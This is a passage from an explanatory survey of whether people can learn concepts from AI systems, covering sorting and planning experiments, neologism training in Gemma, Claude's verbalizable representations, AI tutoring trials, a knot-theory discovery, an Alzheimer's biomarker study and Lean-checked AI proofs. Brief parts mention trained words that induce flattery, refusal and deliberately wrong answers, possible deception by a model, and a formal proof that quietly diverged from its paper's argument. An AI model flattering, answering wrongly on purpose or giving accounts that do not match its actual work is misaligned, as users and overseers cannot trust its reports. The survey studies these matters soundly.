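The researchers recorded every use of the scale, so they could match each person's comparisons with those of 24 sorting programs. Among the 20 people who learned merging first and saw the explanations, the number who used a different method, quick sort, at least once rose from 7 in training to 13 in the test. Quick sort picks one item and divides the others into lighter and heavier ones. Among the 20 who learned merging first without explanations, the number who used merge sort rose from 2 to 9.

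The people who saw part of the machine's method moved towards a different one, while those who saw none of it moved towards the machine's. The pattern may not be real, because the numbers are small, the researchers highlighted whichever method had grown most in each group, and at least a quarter of the test sequences in these two groups matched no known method. If it is real, people may have learned from the explanations that they could avoid wasteful comparisons, and then applied that general idea in their own way. Their quick-sort answers were also somewhat more accurate than their other answers (0.83 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1).

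### Shorter explanations

A more recent experiment, reported in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), compared two ways of explaining the same learned program. It taught people to find a faulty component in an electrical circuit. The best first test divides the possible culprits as evenly as possible. If there are eight, a test that splits them into two groups of four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits.

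Of the 144 people analysed, 40 studied without explanations, 62 read explanations that language models had written from the program, and 42 read brief ones written by experts. The groups' average performance did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related problems, finding a blocked pipe and finding a number in an ordered list. In the main analysis, therefore, none of the explanations met the ultra-strong criterion.

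Among the 56 people who had done better on the first question, those who read the expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those who studied alone or read the longer explanations. Ai and colleagues suggest that the experts' versions worked because they focused on the central decision rule. They present this as exploratory, and a split based on one question is a rough measure of ability. An experiment on the Island Game could test the idea directly by giving one group the full three-move rule and another a shorter rule that is occasionally wrong.

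### Strategies designed for human planners

The results are more encouraging in planning, where researchers have looked for strategies that suit people's limits from the start. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024) describes the usual task. A player chooses a route through a network whose rewards are hidden. She can click on a point to see its reward, but each click carries a fee, which represents the effort of thinking. The best strategy earns the highest score after fees.

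Suppose the first stop on each route is worth between −4 and 4 points and the last between −48 and 48. Two last stops can then differ by as much as 96 points, but two first stops by at most 8. If each click deducts one point, it makes sense to look at the ends of the routes first, and to stop looking once one of them turns out to be worth 48. People who plan one step at a time from the start use their clicks on stops whose values differ little.

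Frederick Callaway, Falk Lieder and colleagues used an algorithm to find the best strategy for tasks like this, then built an automated tutor that gave people feedback on what they chose to look at. Practice with the tutor improved people's decisions more than conventional training did, and the benefit carried over to a harder task. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) extends the approach to larger problems by separating the choice of a goal from the choice of route. People who learned the resulting strategies did better on problems that required planning up to eight steps ahead.

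Clicks also give researchers better evidence than scores do. They show what a person looked at and in what order, but not why the person chose each click. Researchers can use them to check whether the person follows the algorithm's strategy or gets good results some other way.

An algorithm's strategy may be too irregular to describe. The method in *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) therefore looks for a simple rule that accounts for a large share of the algorithm's choices and leaves out the rest. Showing people these rules as flowcharts improved their planning more than practice with feedback on their results did. In *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (2022), people understood step-by-step instructions more easily than the earlier flowcharts, and the instructions helped them plan a road trip and choose a mortgage.

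The Island Game suggests that seeing a machine's exact rule can make people play worse. A flowchart of a simpler rule gives them less of the machine's knowledge, but they can use it, and it can improve their decisions even though it differs from the machine's rule. Researchers can count how often the simple rule and the original strategy disagree, then decide how much accuracy to give up for a rule that people will follow.

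## Can language models teach people what they know?

Unlike AlphaZero and KataGo, a language model can answer questions in ordinary sentences, so the simplest way to learn what it knows would be to ask. But its answer may be wrong. For example, Claude's explanation of how it added two numbers described carrying the 1, but it had used a different method. Asking works only if the model's description matches the concept it encodes and a person can learn from that description. Researchers have mostly studied these two requirements separately.

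### Asking a model what a new word means

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued that people will need new words for machines' concepts. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google.

A language model converts each word of its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers add an invented word to the vocabulary, say "blick", and give it the starting embedding of an ordinary word such as "accurate" or "single". They put it into requests like "Give me a blick answer" and pair each request with two answers, one that displays a chosen concept and one that doesn't. For brevity, the pair might be a one-sentence answer and one of Gemma's usual long answers. Training then adjusts the new word's embedding until it makes the first kind of answer more likely. The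 rest of the network doesn't change, so any meaning the model gives to "blick" draws on what it had already learned.

The researchers then ask Gemma what the word means. They ask for synonyms, and they also put twelve open questions to it. A second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condenses the replies to those questions into a longer description. To test a synonym or description, the researchers put it into the request in place of the new word and see whether the answers change in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is

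gap closed = (result with the description − usual result) / (result in the training examples − usual result)

In an early trial, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on example answers averaging 1.2 sentences, while Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9. When asked for synonyms of that word, Gemma included "lack", which looked like a mistake. But when the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8 sentences, closing 65% of the gap. A "lack" recipe for tiramisu read, in part, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models in a way that no person would expect.

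In the main experiment, the researchers trained words for seven concepts on 2,100 examples each and tested them on 100 new questions.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
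| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Figures above 100% mean the answers showed the concept more strongly than the training examples did. On average, the long descriptions did almost as well as the new words, and the synonyms did much worse.

Several of Gemma's synonyms may reflect the embeddings the words started from instead of what training added to them. The word for short answers started from the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for frequent use of "like" started from the embedding of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

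The long descriptions have a different weakness, because the questions about the new word also included an instruction to answer in the new style. Gemini therefore received examples of the behaviour as well as Gemma's description of it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like", Gemini may have relied on how often Gemma used the word rather than on the description. The same could have happened with flattery or short answers, which are just as easy to detect.

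A description can also pass the test but mislead a reader. The highest-scoring description in the table, the one for wrong answers, tells the model to reply with random words or characters, misspell things and be unhelpful. A reader would expect gibberish, but the training examples were deliberately incorrect answers, which can be fluent and confident. Random characters would also count as wrong, so the description could score well without capturing the concept. The chess learner was in a similar position when her rule about exposed kings fitted all eight labels.

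Plug-in evaluation shows whether a description works as an instruction to a model, but the example of "lack" shows that such a description may help a person very little. The study had no human learners and did not measure concept acquisition or learning from interaction. Researchers could test for acquisition by giving people a description and a mixed set of new answers, then asking them which answers the new word had produced.

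People had chosen all seven concepts, so they already knew what a good description should contain. Another trained word comes closer to a machine's own concept. The researchers trained it on answers that Gemini, the stronger model, gave a higher probability than a reference answer, and no person had decided what makes an answer probable for Gemini. With the new word, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% with five examples in its prompt instead. It may have partly learned that short answers tend to be more probable, since 63% of its answers were also short. The main text doesn't report how Gemma described this word.

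*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post on the same research, acknowledges that nobody yet knows when such self-descriptions succeed. It suggests that they may be less likely to succeed when a concept has less to do with the choice of particular words. Good positional play in chess would be such a concept.

### What a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* helps explain why a model can describe only some of what it uses. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated the direction in the model's activations that, on average over a thousand texts, makes it more likely to say that word, now or later. They then split each vector for an ordinary concept into a part made from a few of these word directions and a remainder.

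The verbalizable part typically accounted for only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance, but it had most of the influence on what the model said. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. When they replaced the verbalizable part of the vector for the model's choice with that of another item, the other item appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest of the vector instead.

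Claude can also use information that is absent from the verbalizable part. When it continues a passage that has line breaks at a fixed width, it puts the breaks in about the right places, so it must track the length of each line. While Claude did this, the researchers found no numbers among its verbalizable representations, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties did not move the breaks. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and Claude answered 46. The same replacement then changed its answer to 65. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, compares such automatic skills to the way people speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

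The line-length result is encouraging for teaching because Claude, when asked, could report information it had been using without stating it. A learner may therefore get more from asking a specific question than from asking how the model does something in general. But she has to know what to ask, and she is least likely to know that when people lack the concept.

The 6–7% figure does not measure the share of a model's knowledge that people could learn. The researchers measured it on concepts that already have names, and their main method has directions only for single vocabulary items. Even a familiar idea like "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in a text meant to hijack a model) shows up as two separate words. A concept unique to the model would have no word, so the method could miss it even if the model could explain it in a paragraph. The remainder also includes things people wouldn't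 want to learn, since much of it seems to be grammatical bookkeeping.

A concept that a model cannot put into words may still be learnable from examples, which were all that AlphaZero could offer the grandmasters.

How well a model can explain what it knows may also depend on the task. When the researchers removed the most active verbalizable representations, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on questions that required several unwritten steps of reasoning fell almost to zero. If this pattern holds more widely, a model should be better at explaining a conclusion it reached in steps than a judgement it made at once. Much of AlphaZero's skill consists of judgements made at once, because its network rates a position in a single pass.

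### A tutor that keeps track of the learner

Kim and colleagues propose an approach called agentic interpretability, in which a language model teaches people about itself. Like a good teacher, the model finds out what each person already understands, whereas a written description is the same for every reader. The approach has three components. The model takes the initiative, for instance by offering a clarification that nobody asked for. It teaches over many turns of conversation. Finally, the AI and the person each build a mental model of the other. The AI keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and the person gets better at anticipating the AI.

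The AI's model of the person could be as simple as a record that she said she knew nothing about gravitational waves, or as elaborate as an organised map of what she understands. Kim and colleagues argue that without such a model, the AI would have to guess what she needs or explain everything at length.

Their main example is a hypothetical chess tutor, a version of AlphaZero that can hold a conversation. It would teach within what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, the tasks a learner can do with guidance but not yet alone. The tutor might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would then introduce one of its own concepts under an invented name, "super_chess_37", set puzzles aimed at the gaps in her understanding, and answer her questions.

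The grandmasters in the AlphaZero experiment had none of this help, and a tutor they could talk with could plausibly have taught them more. Kim and colleagues have not built one. The hardest part would be tying what the tutor says to AlphaZero's network, because a language model attached to AlphaZero could give a fluent account of super_chess_37 that had little to do with the network.

Kim and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that models often don't know why they behave as they do, or even when they do badly. For example, a model may handle very long documents poorly and not know to mention it. The researchers reply that people and models can work this out together, in a process they call co-discovery. They compare the model to someone who can tell whether the results of their behaviour are good or bad but doesn't know how to get better ones. A friend can help by asking what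 they would do in various hypothetical cases, until both understand the behaviour better.

This is a good reply, but the model only gives verdicts on particular cases, and the person has to come up with the general idea. She faces the same problem as the learner with eight labels, because many ideas fit any handful of verdicts. In a conversation, though, she has the advantage of choosing the cases. The chess learner who thought that an exposed king was enough to justify the sacrifice could ask about a position with an exposed king but no lead in development, and the program's answer would show her that her rule was wrong. The program only has to apply its concept consistently, not explain it. But the learner still has to think of the rival explanation before she can test it.

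Researchers could also check what a model says about itself by changing its activations during the conversation. Kim and colleagues compare this to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. They accept that teaching through dialogue depends on a cooperative model and would work poorly with a deceptive one.

The paper proposes the approach but reports no experiment, so how well it works is an open question. Trials with people would be expensive, and hard to repeat because no two conversations are alike. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest using language models as stand-ins for human learners while developing the method.

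### Do models know what people find hard?

A tutor that tracks a learner and a model that simulates one both need a fairly good idea of what people find difficult. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of exam questions whose real difficulty was known from students' results. The questions came from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge tests of English reading, and the verbal and mathematics parts of the SAT, a US college admission test. The researchers also gave each model the correct answers.

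The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if a model puts the questions in exactly the same order of difficulty as the students' results and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for medicine to 0.41 for SAT mathematics. Stronger models were not reliably better. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44. The models agreed with one another more than with the students' results, and advanced models tended to underestimate how difficult the questions were.

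One reason may be that the models can usually answer the questions that students find difficult. Among the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were answered correctly by over 90% of the models. Telling a model to act like a weak student made almost no difference. GPT-5 answered 94.6% of the medical questions correctly without this instruction and 93.9% with it. Researchers would learn little about whether a lesson works by testing it on a simulated student that keeps getting the answers right.

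The models were not much better at recognising what they themselves found hard. On average, a model rated a question it got wrong as harder than one it got right only 56% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. This supports the objection that models have limited insight into their own behaviour.

The results don't rule out that a language model could tutor well. Li and colleagues didn't train the models for the task or show them examples of real students' mistakes, and either might help. A tutor in conversation can also see where a particular student goes wrong, which is better evidence than an exam question alone. The study measures something a teacher needs, but not concept acquisition or learning from interaction. It does suggest that greater skill at a subject won't automatically make a model better at teaching it.

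### Are better models better teachers?

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) tested this with 118 people in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*. They describe it as the first large-scale user study designed to measure how well models pass on knowledge. Each participant first discussed strategies for solving a problem with a language model, then had to implement a solution without it. This kept the model from doing the work itself, so it could contribute to the second phase only through what the participant had understood or remembered.

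People tended to get better results when they worked with models that had higher benchmark scores. But the relationship was inconsistent, and the scores were a poor guide to how much some models helped. Shi and colleagues conclude that transferring knowledge is a separate ability, which developers would have to work on directly. They also found that success depended partly on how people and models behaved in the discussion and on the strategies they used.

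This is a fairly narrow test of learning from interaction. Someone who carries out a plan alone must have understood much of it, but may be unable to devise a plan for the next problem. The test also does not show whether the model would itself have followed the strategy it explained, so a good result is not evidence of concept acquisition.

### What people keep afterwards

A language model can improve people's work while they use it but leave them worse off without it. Bastani and colleagues found this in a 2025 trial in which about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with unrestricted access did 48% better during practice but 17% worse than the control group on a later exam without it. Students whose version of GPT-4 gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions largely avoided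 this harm, though *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions that this is not evidence that they learned more than students without AI.

Adults can also learn less when they have AI help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. The paper also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

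Other trials found gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 US undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and about 70% of those students did. All the students then took a test without help, and another about a week later.

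| | Average score without AI access | Gain from AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% | 7.2 points (0.28 standard deviations) |
| Test about a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) |

The first test had only five questions, so the immediate gain was about a third of a question per student. In a simple comparison of two groups this size, the margin of error would be about 0.27 standard deviations. Adjusting for what students knew beforehand could narrow that margin, but the size of the benefit is still quite uncertain. Essays the students wrote without AI a week later were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations.

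The fixed time may help explain why these students did better than Bastani's. Students with and without AI access spent the same time on the task on average, but those with access spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching for information. When students can stop as soon as the exercise is done, they may use AI to finish sooner and study less.

The kind of help people ask for probably matters as well. Contractor and Reyes found that students who used AI mainly to explain things kept their gains, while those who had it write for them lost their advantage once they no longer had the AI. But the students chose how to use it, and those in a hurry to finish may have learned less anyway. The second group was also only 9% of the AI users, which is six or seven people if about half of the 211 students had access. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that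 people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, but people who found the puzzles harder may have been more likely to ask. Bastani's trial is better evidence that the form of help matters, because the researchers decided which version of GPT-4 each student got.

Purpose-built tutors have had more consistently positive results, but it matters what they were compared with. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), students revising for GCSE science, an exam that pupils in England usually take at 16, used either an AI tutor or their usual methods. The tutored group scored 2.56 marks higher on a later test (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.73), about a third of a standard deviation. However, 31% of the students dropped out before that test, more of them from the control group, which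 could have biased the result in either direction.

Comparing language models with human tutors is a harder test. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools, run by the mathematics platform Eedi and the Google team behind the tutor LearnLM. Pupils supported by LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had only human tutors. Success on new topics is better evidence of learning than success on the problem just discussed. Several of the human tutors said they had learned new teaching methods from the model.

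There is no simple rule about who benefits. Contractor and Reyes cite one experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones, and another in which adults with less education kept some of their gains. Most of these trials used older models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Newer models contain more knowledge, but they may also be better able to do the whole exercise for the student.

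All of these trials measured learning from interaction. None tested whether students could predict the model's answers or had come to share its concepts, and all covered subjects that people already understood. A language model can teach such subjects well without using the same methods itself, as Claude could teach carrying the 1, because people have already written many explanations of them. A model trying to teach a concept of its own would have no such explanations to draw on, and nobody could check its lesson against a textbook.

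## Can people understand the world better without knowing what the system knows?

A scientist who uses an AI system usually wants to understand something other than the system, such as knots, proteins or a disease. She can check her ideas against what she is studying, and an idea can pass that check whether or not it matches what the system knows. This suggests people can learn a good deal from a superhuman system without finding out what it knows.

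### The argument

The reasoning has three premises:

1. People understand a subject better when their ideas fit the subject better. Whether those ideas also match an AI system's is a separate matter.
2. A system can help people improve their ideas by showing them where to look, by supplying answers they can check, or by producing counterexamples.
3. People can use this help without knowing which concepts the system encodes.

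If all three hold, people can come to understand a subject better without matching anything inside the system.

Assessing the first premise requires a test of understanding. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) takes one from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. In their view, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, a chemist who understands gases knows that pressure will build up in a sealed can in a fire, without calculating how much. Because the test is based on what people can do, it avoids the philosopher Carl Hempel's objection that understanding is merely a psychological by-product of science.

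Accurate predictions alone do not give people understanding. Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the products of every chemical reaction. Chemists who had to consult it for each new reaction would have the answers but would not understand the chemistry. The paper puts AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, in the same class as this oracle, but allows that people might later gain understanding with its help.

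Krenn and colleagues also asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them reach new ideas, and distinguished three roles. A computer can act as a microscope, calculating what no experiment can yet measure. It can be a source of inspiration, finding surprises for people to explain. Or it could be an agent of understanding, generalising ideas and applying them to new cases itself, though in 2022 they had found no example.

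A computer search for the structure of ammonia (NH₃) at high pressure unexpectedly found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The researchers recognised this as ionisation, a familiar process in acid-base chemistry, and the principle now helps chemists think about matter under pressure without running a simulation. The search presumably contained no concept of ionisation for the researchers to learn, just as chess endgame tables contain no concepts for players to learn.

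The third premise is harder to assess when the helper is a trained neural network. People have to find out at least something about such a network to learn from it where to look. A discovery in knot theory shows that they may need to find out very little.

### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a piece of string with its ends joined. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same however one bends or stretches the loop. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others are geometric, because the space around most knots has exactly one hyperbolic geometry, a kind of curved geometry, so volumes and lengths in that space are also invariants. The two kinds come from very different parts of mathematics, and few results had connected them.

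In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) tested their suspicion that a knot's geometry is connected to its signature. They trained a small network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. On new knots it was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for a baseline, and it was never off by more than 2. The signature is easy to calculate directly, so the predictions were useful only as evidence that the geometry contained information about it.

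The researchers then asked which measurements the network relied on. For each measurement xᵢ they calculated

rᵢ = average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|

where L is the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction is. A large rᵢ means that a small change in that measurement makes a big difference to the loss. Three of the numbers stood out, and a new network that received only those three did as well as the original.

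All three measurements describe the shape of one surface. If we thicken the knot into a tube, the tube's surface has a short way round, called the meridian, and a long way round, called the longitude. If we cut the surface along both and lay it flat, we get a parallelogram. An ordinary number λ describes one side, and a complex number μ describes the other. μ counts as two measurements because it has a real and an imaginary part.

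The mathematicians, not the network, combined these into a single quantity, which they called the natural slope:

slope = Re(λ/μ) = λ × Re(μ) / |μ|²

Re means the real part. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles, and it is zero for a rectangle. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the measurements for two knots:

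| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | Half the slope | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevedore knot | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −9.30 | −8 |

Half the slope is close to the signature for both knots. A knot's signature is always even, so one could guess it by rounding half the slope to the nearest even number. That gives the right answer for the stevedore knot, but it gives −10 for the other, whose signature is −8.

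A simple linear model that used only the slope also reached 78% accuracy. Davies and colleagues infer that the slope captures everything the network had extracted about the signature. Equal scores don't quite prove this, because two models can be right equally often about different knots. They also don't show that the network calculates the slope as a step toward its answer.

### How the first conjecture failed

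The mathematicians first guessed that the gap between twice the signature, σ, and the slope could not be much larger than the volume of the space around the knot. In symbols, they conjectured that fixed numbers c₁ and c₂ exist such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

The conjecture held for several large collections of knots. The mathematicians then looked for counterexamples by generating about 36,000 unusual knots, made by braiding strands and joining the ends, and they found some.

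A result in the proofs paper explains why. Suppose three strands of a knot run side by side in the same direction and are twisted together through q full turns. When q is large, the slope is −9q and twice the signature is −8q, give or take a fixed amount. The gap between them grows by about 1 with every turn while the volume stays below a fixed limit, so whatever c₁ and c₂ are, the conjecture fails after enough turns.

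The twisting also creates a very short loop in the space around the knot. Mathematicians measure this with the injectivity radius, which is roughly half the length of the shortest loop that cannot shrink to a point. It was also among the measurements to which the network was most sensitive, after the first three. Adding it gave an inequality that the mathematicians could prove, for some fixed number c:

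|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

For knots with very short loops, the right-hand side becomes large enough to allow for the extra gap. The largest c that any knot in their data required was 0.234, and they think 0.3 may be enough for all knots.

The proof does not use the network. It constructs a surface whose edge is the knot, like a soap film on a loop of wire, with the edge winding around the knot by an amount close to the natural slope. An older theorem by Gordon and Litherland gives the signature as half that winding plus a term that cannot exceed a limit set by the surface's complexity. So the signature must be near half the slope whenever the surface is simple.

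| | The network | The theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | About a dozen measurements | Slope, volume and injectivity radius |
| Gives | One predicted signature | A limit on how far twice the signature can be from the slope |
| Holds for | 78% of the test knots | Every hyperbolic knot |
| Reason to believe it | Its record on test knots | A proof |

The mathematicians' understanding also passes de Regt and Dieks's test, because someone who has followed the argument can tell without calculating that heavily twisted knots will have a large gap. This holds whether or not the network represents anything like a slope, so the case supports the third premise. The researchers did need to know which inputs affected the network, but that is much less than knowing its concepts.

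### Did people find only the easy part?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thinks the network's contribution was small. *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021) breaks the project into eleven steps and finds that only two used machine learning, predicting the signature and choosing three measurements. Davis argues that ordinary statistics would probably have worked just as well, because there were only about a dozen inputs and the relation turned out to be simple. He also objects to the claim that AI "guided intuition", arguing that a teacher would never try to give students an intuition by reporting that a pattern holds in most of a million examples.

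This is a fair account of who did what, though Davis did not run the statistical analysis he proposes. It doesn't weaken the argument that a match is unnecessary, since a simpler tool could also have shown people where to look. But it raises the worry that people recover only the parts of a system's knowledge that are simple enough to write down, and that they would probably have found without the system.

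With knots, there seems to have been little else to learn from the network, because it was no more accurate than the slope alone. A better test is the same project's other result, on a 40-year-old conjecture that certain short polynomials can be calculated from large diagrams of points and arrows, some with 362,880 points. The network predicted the polynomials well, and the parts of the diagrams that most affected its predictions contained a larger share of one type of arrow than the mathematicians had expected. Thinking about this led them to a way of dividing each diagram into two pieces, and to a proof that a simple formula gives the polynomial when the division is the right one.

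The claim that every division of this kind works held in about three million cases that the researchers checked, but they have not proved it. A proof would settle the original conjecture. Davis accepts that deep learning did much more here and that ordinary statistics could not have replaced it. So people can recover something substantial that isn't obvious. It is hard to say how often this happens, because researchers rarely publish cases in which they studied a successful network and found no pattern.

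### Discovery and justification

The philosopher Eamon Duede uses the same knot theorem to answer colleagues who doubt that scientists can gain knowledge from networks they don't understand. Their doubt is reasonable, because if the only reason to believe a claim is that a network produced it, people who don't understand the network can't assess that reason. Anyone can inspect a trained network's weights, but *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) explains that nobody can in general say what rules the weights implement. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) adds that the training procedure is quite transparent and only the trained network is opaque.

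Duede's reply draws on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with a claim, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. A network's opacity matters when its output is the claim that needs support, but not when the output only suggests what to investigate and scientists support their finding in some other way. A proof establishes the knot theorem, so mathematicians can ignore the 22% of test knots that the network got wrong.

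Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a proof can establish a result without relying on anything the network contributed. In medicine, testing a system's suggestion independently may require years of trials. Until those trials are finished, doctors may be tempted to treat a promising suggestion as a finding.

### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

A medical example also shows what looking inside a network can add. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on these fragments and other human DNA, including the chemical tags (methylation) that help control genes. A classifier built on Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, describes working with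 Prima Mente to find out how the classifier does this.

The researchers expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's. They broke the model's activations down into simpler features and traced which ones affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but nobody had systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

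The researchers then tested the idea directly, without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length for each of 354 regions of the genome, or 2,478 in total. They kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in their original group of 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and combined them in a simple formula. They tested the formula on 25 people from a different study.

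The results below are AUROC scores, which give the probability that the formula rates a randomly chosen patient as more likely to have the disease than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Measures used | Score on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
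| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Fragment length probably did better than guessing, but the evidence that it beats the older measures is weak because the intervals overlap a lot. The combined formula scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's disease dataset. Goodfire takes this as a hint that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but a formula that didn't work on data from other studies would give the same result.

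Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length could also be an artefact of how the samples were collected. For example, blood cells that burst during storage release long pieces of DNA. If a clinic stored patients' samples for longer than healthy people's, a model could learn to detect the longer storage. The 25 people came from another study, which makes this less likely, but both studies could have the same flaw. The company says that validation in larger groups is under way. On its page *Life Sciences*, it already calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering such a model, which is premature for a test on 25 people.

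The philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that to learn from a model, scientists chiefly need evidence for the link between the model and its subject, and that the model's opacity is a lesser obstacle. The Alzheimer's study illustrates this. Suppose Goodfire is right that Pleiades uses fragment length, but larger studies find that fragment length reflects storage times. People would have acquired one of the model's concepts but learned nothing about the disease. If Goodfire misread the network, but fragment length still turned out to track the disease in thousands of patients, doctors would have a useful marker despite the mistake.

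Inspection can still save a lot of time by suggesting which of many possible signals to try first, and Goodfire presents this as its main contribution. We don't know how much time it saved here, because a researcher who had read the cancer studies might have tried fragment length without knowing about Pleiades. One could measure the benefit by giving several teams the same blood data, showing only half of them the inspection results, and counting how many hypotheses each team tests before finding one that holds up in new patients.

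### When a computer has checked the proof

Mathematicians now also receive finished answers from AI systems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unnamed internal model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, about 300 of the results also had a version in a formal language.

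Lean is the main language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and the computer checks that each one follows from those before it. If the theorem is stated correctly and the proof passes the check, the theorem is almost certainly true. OpenAI accepts that the results without this check may contain errors, and it has already retracted or amended several papers.

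A successful check doesn't mean that the accompanying paper is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. To show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, it deliberately uses a wrong argument that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a valid proof, which the computer accepted. But that proof used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the check didn't reveal the error in the original argument.

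Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a more important result. In September, OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. One step in the paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean version needs five because it sums a different infinite series, so it proves slightly less. Another estimate differs in both its result and its method.

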